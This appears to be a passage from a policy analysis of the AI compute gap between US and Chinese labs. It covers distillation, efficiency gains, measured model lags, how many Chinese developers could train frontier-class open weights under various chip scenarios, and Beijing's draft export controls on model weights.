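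The Institute for Progress has tried to put numbers on this. As ChinaTalk describes the estimate, a 16-fold compute advantage should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months, judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, then recovers about 6.5 months for the Chinese labs. 80,000 Hours compares this to having four times as many chips. These figures fit a simple rule in which each doubling of the compute ratio adds 3.25 months:

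lag in months = 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio)

| American compute as a multiple of Chinese | Lag without distillation | Lag if distillation recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 months | 1 month |
| 16 | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 50 | 18 months | 12 months |
| 100 | 22 months | 15 months |

The rule only partly supports the first reading. 80,000 Hours says the United States makes about 50 times as much AI compute as China. Under the rule, if the ratio of US to Chinese labs' compute rose from 16 to 50 as the new chips came into use, the lag would grow by only about five months. If Chinese labs lost all the compute they rent, the ratio would rise from 16 to about 20, adding one month to the lag. ChinaTalk's six-month figure for the rental rule is a lead in compute, so it isn't directly comparable with these estimates.

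With the ratio of five in the table's first line, compute alone predicts a lag close to the one analysts observe, which leaves almost nothing for distillation to explain. The estimate of distillation's effect therefore depends heavily on whether 5 or 16 is the better figure. Comparing labs makes more sense than comparing countries, because most of America's chips don't train frontier models, but labs publish less about their compute.

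The rule comes from past data and would fail if AI systems began to do much of the research themselves. A developer with more chips could then run more automated researchers and use their work to extend its lead. CNAS (2026) warns that this point is close and notes that MiniMax, a Chinese start-up, says its M2.7 model helped with its own training. If models did such work on a large scale, the compounding argument would be much stronger than it appears from the table.

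American labs may find it harder to keep growing so quickly, though. Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, and Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more directly on total chip production once they use a much larger share of the world's chips.

### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends it a very large number of questions or tasks, records the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to reproduce them. This saves the compute needed to find good answers by trial and error.

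Distillation has grown in scale. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to Chinese companies, including 13 million to MiniMax. In September, according to ChinaTalk, it attributed 151 million to Alibaba alone. Much of this distillation targeted coding, which suits the method well because tests can check whether copied code works, and the files a model edits and the commands it runs remain visible even when its reasoning is hidden.

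Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect mass querying. Anthropic says early results suggest these measures have cut the data available to distillers by 90% to 99%. But it expects people to get around the barriers, and Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign accounts.

American companies have an interest in stressing distillation, because they want the government to protect their models. Anthropic attributes how close Chinese labs are to American ones to talent, loopholes in the export controls and distillation. Lin reports that Moonshot, one of the companies Anthropic accuses, has denied that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation and credits a new architecture. Both companies could be partly right. In testimony to a House committee, Chan (2026) argues that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and doesn't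 fully explain the Chinese labs' progress.

Distillation is one of several benefits of being second, none of which would help a Chinese lab take the lead. ChinaTalk points out that training data and practice tasks for reinforcement learning often get much cheaper a few months after the leading labs buy them. A follower also wastes less compute on ideas that others have shown to fail.

### Efficiency

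V4-Pro has a sparse design, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. If each token had used all 1.6 trillion, pretraining would have taken about 33 times as much compute, or 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A dense model of that size would probably have been better, but few Chinese developers would have had enough compute to train it.

Chan lists several other savings. DeepSeek's sparse attention reduces the compute needed to process long texts, and Z.ai has adopted it. Moonshot built a different kind of attention for texts of up to a million tokens. Alibaba and Moonshot have also released models with 4-bit weights, which need less memory, although researchers have found that very low precision can make a model worse.

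These techniques help Chinese developers get more out of their chips, but they do less to close the gap with American labs, which can also use the methods that DeepSeek and others publish. Epoch AI's Anson Ho, cited by ChinaTalk, sees little reason to expect labs with less compute to discover such improvements faster, since they can run fewer experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

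Efficiency matters more when a task has a fixed difficulty. A business that needs a model to handle customer complaints benefits greatly from a cheaper way to train and run one, however much better the best American model is. Chan attributes a similar goal to Chinese policymakers, saying they care more about wide use of AI than about the frontier.

### What the measured lag shows

Most published figures for the gap between US and Chinese models measure how long ago the best American model reached the best Chinese model's current level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap, which nobody can observe yet, is how long the Chinese model's developer will need to reach today's frontier.

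| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | best Chinese and American models, average over several years | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AI Futures Project | expected Chinese lag | 3 to 6 months |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro and the best closed models, in reasoning | 3 to 6 months |
| Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* | possible Chinese lag after the latest restrictions | up to 9 months |

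The second line covers a shorter period and may include open-weight models that aren't Chinese, so it doesn't show that China has nearly caught up. Ahmed also cites an Epoch AI estimate that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 lags by six to seven months, which is close to the long-run average. All these lags are probably somewhat too short because they are based on release dates, and American labs often use their best models internally for a while before releasing them. ChinaTalk adds about two months to account for this.

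So far, the lag has stayed near seven months instead of growing as the first reading predicts, even though American companies have added far more compute than Chinese ones. But the Chinese models in these comparisons came out before the November rental rule, and their developers could distil American models more easily than they can now. The steady lag is therefore evidence only that Chinese developers could keep up under those earlier conditions.

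The gap looks wider in scores from November, which Ahmed reports as 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A difference in points doesn't convert directly into months, and one American release can open a gap that the next Chinese release partly closes. Even so, Xiang Ligang, the Chinese analyst, told Global Times that the gap "could persist for quite some time".

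Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have themselves called limited access to advanced chips a major constraint, according to Feith. Alibaba's Eddie Wu has since said that his company's shortage could get worse over the next two years, Hindustan Times reports. These complaints don't prove that China is falling further behind, because American companies are short of chips too. 80,000 Hours reports that Amazon doesn't expect to meet its cloud customers' demand in 2026 or 2027. Chinese executives may also be emphasizing the shortage to explain delays to investors or to persuade Beijing to let in more Nvidia chips.

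Release delays are stronger evidence. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, and a source cited by Lin thought the US rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that losing all overseas compute could lengthen the time between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year.

Such delays would lengthen the measured lag even if each new model were as good as planned. A developer's latest model is three months old on average if releases are six months apart, and six months old if they are a year apart. The effect would be smaller for China as a whole if several developers released models at different times.

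## How many Chinese developers can produce frontier-class weights

About ten Chinese developers pretrain their own large models. At least four are probably frontier-class, meaning their best model is no more than about a year behind the best available anywhere. Most of the ten have also published open weights, which anyone can download and run. Scarce compute limits how many can keep training such models, but whether they publish them also depends on revenue, security and the Chinese government.

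### The present producers

| Developer | Recent large model | Weights | Main source of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, 3 trillion parameters) | K3 open, with a paid licence for large commercial users | rented, preferably abroad |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro (April 2026, 1.6 trillion) | open | probably Nvidia for pretraining, Ascends for much of its serving |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.4 (November 2026, built on a 750-billion-parameter model) | GLM-5.3 open | partly rented abroad; building its own site |
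| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max (November 2026) | flagship closed, many smaller models open | its own cloud, with Nvidia chips and its own designs |
| Tencent | Hy4 (November 2026) | several earlier models open | its own data centres and leased capacity abroad |
| ByteDance | Seed series | flagship closed | its own data centres and large rented clusters abroad |
| Baidu | ERNIE 5.0 (more than 2 trillion) | flagship closed | its own cloud, partly with its own chips |
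| Meituan | LongCat-2.0 (1.6 trillion) | open | more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips |
| MiniMax | M series | open | rented |
| Xiaomi | MiMo series (around 1 trillion) | open | little public information |

Huawei and China Telecom also train language models from scratch, but their largest known models are older or much smaller than most of these.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in late November, the highest score among the ten Chinese developers. Ahmed reports that Anthropic led the index and that OpenAI, Google and Meta also ranked above Moonshot. Part of the gap is new, because the index had recently added tests on which Chinese models do slightly worse.

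Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek have the strongest claim to being frontier-class developers. Published estimates put Z.ai and DeepSeek well under a year behind the frontier. Alibaba very probably belongs with them. The evidence for other developers is thinner. LongCat-2.0, for example, did well on a software engineering test, but one test is weak evidence of general ability.

None of these developers has trained a model at close to the scale of the largest American runs. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites an Epoch AI figure of roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest Chinese runs, about twice V4-Pro's pretraining. That seems plausible for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. If "A95B" means the model uses 95 billion parameters per token, training it on an assumed 35 trillion tokens would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

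Counting releases can overstate how many developers are pretraining new models. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 builds on a model the company already had, while GLM-5.5, a new model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, is late. Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026) describes Z.ai's strategy as putting more compute into post-training on the same base. Moonshot has instead focused on larger pretraining runs. A developer can keep improving an old base for a while, but it probably needs a new one eventually to stay close to the frontier.

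Mistral in France and Meta and Nvidia in the United States also publish weights. US controls don't limit their compute, and Nvidia makes the chips. Meta's best model outscores Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Chan told Congress in April that most of the top American models were closed. He also noted that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights. If Chinese developers stopped publishing, the best open models would probably get worse for a time, but open weights wouldn't disappear.

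### How scarcity sorts the developers

The large platforms bought chips and built data centres before the latest restrictions, and they can use money from their other businesses to pay for more. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, told The Straits Times that Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba are therefore best placed to compete for domestic compute. He considers Moonshot and MiniMax the most vulnerable because they would have to rent from their rivals.

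Alibaba's capital spending was 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion) in the July to September quarter alone, ABC News reports. That is about as much as Moonshot had raised in 2026 by late August, according to Huxiu. Alibaba's spending also covers things other than AI, but Moonshot has to pay for staff and for serving its users out of the money it raised.

DeepSeek is an intermediate case. It raised about 50 billion yuan from outside investors and was seeking another 50 billion, and its founder reportedly hoped to spend the money within half a year. The first 50 billion would roughly cover the 160,000 Ascends it wants for Inner Mongolia. But Huxiu puts the combined annualised revenue of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot at about $2 billion, compared with more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. The start-ups therefore depend on investors to fund most of their compute.

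Even the platforms are small by American standards. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts China's AI investment at 15% to 20% of the American level. It forecasts 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) of investment in 2026, twice the 2025 figure, and more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027.

Start-ups also have to divide their compute between research and customers. Shen (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers in July, days after releasing Kimi K3, because it was short of compute. After the K3.1 Pro release in October, subscribers complained about tighter limits. Huxiu's *KIMI之殇* (2026) reports that one developer, in a small test with two accounts, calculated that the old plan had bought 1.94 times as much use as the new one.

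The same article puts China's token use in June at about 500 trillion a day, nearly four times the figure for December 2025. If a model the size of V4-Flash processed all those tokens, a day of serving would take about 1.3 times as much arithmetic as pretraining V4-Pro. The real figure could be much lower, since services reuse stored results for repeated text and many calls go to smaller models. Still, the comparison shows why serving a popular model can use up the compute needed to train its successor.

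The state also influences who gets chips first. Beijing decides which companies may import H200s. Several large internet companies each got about 10,000, enough to pretrain a model of V4-Pro's size in about a month, so one such allocation can determine whether a start-up keeps producing frontier-class weights. It is harder to tell how far officials also direct Huawei's deliveries, but a place near the front of the queue matters a great deal when DeepSeek and others wait more than a year for chips.

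Companies that only build applications have much less at stake. Jia Zijian, who runs an education technology company, told AFP that very few of them train their own models, and that those that do don't need very powerful chips (*US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, The Straits Times).

### Delays and closed releases in 2026

Moonshot is the clearest example of a developer that could lose its place among frontier developers. It released a major model every six months from July 2025 to July 2026. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a person familiar with its operations doesn't expect Kimi K4 until around mid-2027 and thinks compute inside China couldn't replace what Moonshot rents abroad. The company has been looking for chips to rent in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on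 their processors.

GSMinfo's *Ограничения США и защита OpenAI и Anthropic затормозили разработку ИИ-моделей в Китае* (2026) reports that Moonshot also dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. At an assumed rental price of $4 per chip-hour, the money would have bought 37.5 million chip-hours. That is enough for 11 to 16 runs of V4-Pro's size, depending on the conversion from Blackwells to H100e, or for one run ten times as large. A single contract like this can therefore determine whether a start-up is able to train a larger model.

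One of the sources in The Business Times blamed GLM-5.5's lateness partly on better American defences against distillation. These defences and the chip rules may hurt different developers most, because even a company with plenty of compute may have relied on American models' answers to train its own.

Reports of mergers or pooled clusters among the leading developers are harder to find. Selling to an American company is also less of an option now. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, but Beijing had the deal reversed. Manus makes AI agents and isn't one of the ten, but in ChinaTalk's view, the draft Chinese export rules would let officials block similar deals by refusing a licence.

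Some developers have become less open. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest Qwen flagship, apparently Qwen4-Max, without its weights. Moonshot shared technical details of K3 but requires large commercial users to buy a licence, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026).

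A company short of money for chips has more reason to charge, so scarcity may have contributed to both decisions. But Ding and Anderson connect Alibaba's release to worries about cyberattacks and to the Chinese government's proposals. Alibaba is also among the developers with the most compute, so having more chips doesn't necessarily lead a developer to release more open weights.

### Three scenarios for the end of 2028

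The number of developers that can still train large models depends on the total compute, how they divide it, and the size of their training runs. The scenarios below use simple assumptions to illustrate this and are not forecasts.

| Scenario | How the total is built | Compute at the end of 2028 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign access restored | The Institute for Progress's 8.8 million for the end of 2027, plus one more year of the same growth (4.2 million) | 13 million |
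| The rules of November 2026 hold | The same series without chips rented abroad (6.0 million), plus one more year of growth (2.4 million), rounded down | 8 million |
| Domestic chips only | About 2 million Chinese-made H100e at the end of 2026, plus 1 million in 2027 and 2 million in 2028 | 5 million |

The 2 million H100e for 2028 in the last row includes about 1 million that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make with Chinese HBM. The rest comes from chips with cheaper memory and from other companies' designs. In this scenario, smuggling has stopped, and the Nvidia chips now in China have worn out or are being used to serve users.

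A developer needs many more chips than its main pretraining run occupies. Suppose it does one such run a year, spends four times as much again on experiments, failed attempts and post-training, and uses three quarters of its chips to serve customers. Then

H100e needed = (H100e-hours of the run × 5) ÷ (8,760 hours × 0.25)

V4-Pro's pretraining takes 7.8 million H100e-hours at 35% utilisation, which works out to about 18,000 H100e. A run fifty times as large, about the size of the largest published estimate as of September 2025, requires 890,000 H100e. That figure is reasonable, since OpenAI and probably Anthropic already had more at the end of 2025.

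The last assumption is that the largest developer has 20% of the national compute, the next two have 12% and 8%, three more have 3% each, and the last four have 1% each, which leaves 47% for everyone else in the country. ByteDance's reported cluster with Oracle would by itself be 18% of the total for the end of 2026, so a top share of 20% isn't extreme.

| | V4-Pro's size | Ten times larger | Fifty times larger |
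|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 9.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| H100e needed per developer | 18,000 | 180,000 | 890,000 |
| Developers, foreign access restored | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Developers, rules hold | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Developers, domestic chips only | 10 | 3 | 0 |

The domestic scenario uses a utilisation of 25%, which is between the results Huawei and the Shenzhen researchers achieved on Ascends. This lower utilisation raises the requirements by 40%.

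Ten developers have enough compute for a run of V4-Pro's size in every scenario, so US chip controls are very unlikely to stop Chinese developers from producing weights as good as today's. The controls affect larger runs much more. The counts in the last column could easily be off by one or two. If developers put half their chips into training instead of a quarter, six could do runs ten times V4-Pro's size in the domestic scenario, and one could do a run fifty times its size.

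How China divides its chips matters as much as how many it has. If the ten developers split them equally, each would have about 265,000 H100e in the domestic scenario, enough for the training run ten times larger but not the one fifty times larger. If the two largest developers in the uneven split pooled their chips, they would have 1.6 million H100e, enough for one run of the largest size. The government could therefore create a national champion at the expense of other developers.

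A developer also needs its chips in one place. Huawei says its technology will soon connect up to 100,000 accelerators. If these were 960DTs, which are about as fast as an H100 at 8-bit precision, the largest training run would take about seven and a half months at 25% utilisation. That is possible but slow, and a cluster that size would have frequent failures.

The restored-access scenario could happen fairly quickly if Washington granted licences. Ahmed cites a Bloomberg report that the November rule has left data centres in the region with excess capacity. Other customers will probably take those chips if Chinese companies stay away for long. The scenario where the rules hold may also overstate Moonshot's position, because it keeps the developers' shares constant even though Moonshot depends most on foreign rentals and would lose them.

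If American training runs kept growing by a factor of 4.2 a year, the largest at the end of 2028 would use about 3.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, some 70 times the biggest run in the table. That ratio doesn't translate directly into a lag, but a model of V4-Pro's size would probably not be frontier-class by then. In that case, the number of Chinese frontier-class developers would be closer to the figures in the last two columns than to ten.

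### Beijing's own limits on model exports

Chinese developers may also find it harder to publish what they train. Reuters reported in July 2026 that Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. According to the version in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss export limits and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. Anthropic's Mythos and other American models had increased the officials' concern about security.

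A formal proposal followed on 16 October. The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that adds 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them in AI. ChinaTalk says the draft would require a licence to export the weights and private technical details of a model that meets any one of three tests:

- it took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
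- it ranks in the global top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or training efficiency.

By ChinaTalk's count, no released Chinese model had met the compute test by 20 October. A training run ten times the size of V4-Pro's would fall just short. More models meet the parameter test, because mixture-of-experts models have many parameters for the compute they use. Four recent models from Moonshot, Baidu and Alibaba already exceed its threshold. Most of the next flagships would too, including GLM-5.5, DeepSeek's planned model with 8 trillion parameters, and the models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters that Alibaba announced in September.

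The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule, in which the limits apply to models trained on "important data", a legal category for information that could harm national security or the economy if leaked. But Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* lists training on such data as a separate restriction, which fits ChinaTalk's account.

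According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the draft would ban some exports outright, including models trained on China's most sensitive data and offered as services, and certain AI tools for generating malicious code that could attack critical systems. The proposed ban on malicious-code tools may already be affecting open models. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Hy4 and K3.1 Pro before release.

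The Ministry of Commerce denies that it wants to stop open releases. In answers to reporters, published in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), it promises automatic licences for open-source AI, with approval more or less on filing. Developers would need no licence for weights already in the public domain, or for serving a model to foreign customers through an app or an API, a connection that lets customers' software use the model without receiving its weights. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) gives the official argument that the danger is uncontrolled spread and that most AI technology would remain free to export.

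The early evidence supports the ministry. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing within a week of the announcement, according to a state media account relayed in etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026). But even if the system approves everything today, it gives officials advance notice of each release. For Colville, the main open question is whether automatic licences will be extra paperwork or a new form of control.

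The consultation closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal on 3 December. Only the registration requirement is in force. The draft exempts weights that are already public, so, as ChinaTalk notes, developers have a reason to publish large models before the rule is final. The proposal could increase open releases for a few months and reduce them later.

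### What the number of producers changes

If ten developers can train a model with a dangerous ability and nine keep it private, the tenth can still release it publicly. Nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, and users can remove many of the safeguards. Ding and Anderson cite researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, who said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

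Suppose each of n developers publishes with probability p and they decide independently. The chance that at least one publishes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 30%, the figures for some of the counts in the scenarios are:

| Developers able to train the model | Chance that at least one publishes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 97% |
| 6 | 88% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 1 | 30% |

The 30% is arbitrary, but the pattern holds for other values. Cutting the number of developers from ten to six changes little, while cutting it from three to one changes a lot. Even the tightest chip controls may therefore have little effect on whether a given ability becomes public, unless they leave only one or two developers. Developers outside China that publish weights also count towards n.

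Developers don't decide independently whether to publish their weights, though. The Ministry of Commerce could stop all of them at once by refusing licenses, and official enthusiasm for open source could persuade all of them to publish. So China's licensing system may matter more than the number of companies. Having fewer producers would still make voluntary restraint easier, since each could watch the others and would lose less by waiting. It would also help Washington and Beijing check an agreement about the largest models. But restraint could fail even with only two producers if the one behind sees open weights as its best way to win users.

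Scarcity could also reduce the number of developers that publish frontier-class weights faster than the number that can produce them. Start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have published many of China's best open models, partly because free weights win users and trust that a young company can't easily buy. At least two of the four start-ups in the table, Moonshot and MiniMax, are also among the developers most exposed to losing rented chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, the three platforms most likely to be left with the largest clusters, have other ways to reach customers, and ByteDance and Alibaba keep their flagship models closed.

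Many people would see that outcome as a loss. When only a few companies can make a capable model, they set its price, decide who may use it and can withdraw it. A government can also put pressure on three companies more easily than on thirty. Open weights let a business or public agency run a model on its own machines, where no supplier can cut it off, and let outside researchers examine it. Chan gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. According to the July report on Beijing's plans, many businesses' costs would be expected to rise if they lost access to Chinese models.

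Part of this benefit doesn't require publishing the newest weights. Several companies competing to sell API access would keep prices down, and the Chinese draft doesn't restrict such sales. Developers could also publish a model's weights some months after its release, once they and others had tested what it can do. Customers would still depend on their suppliers for the best models, so this compromise works better with six producers than with two. The case for a few careful producers is stronger for the most dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in critical systems, because one release can do harm that competition among the others doesn't undo.
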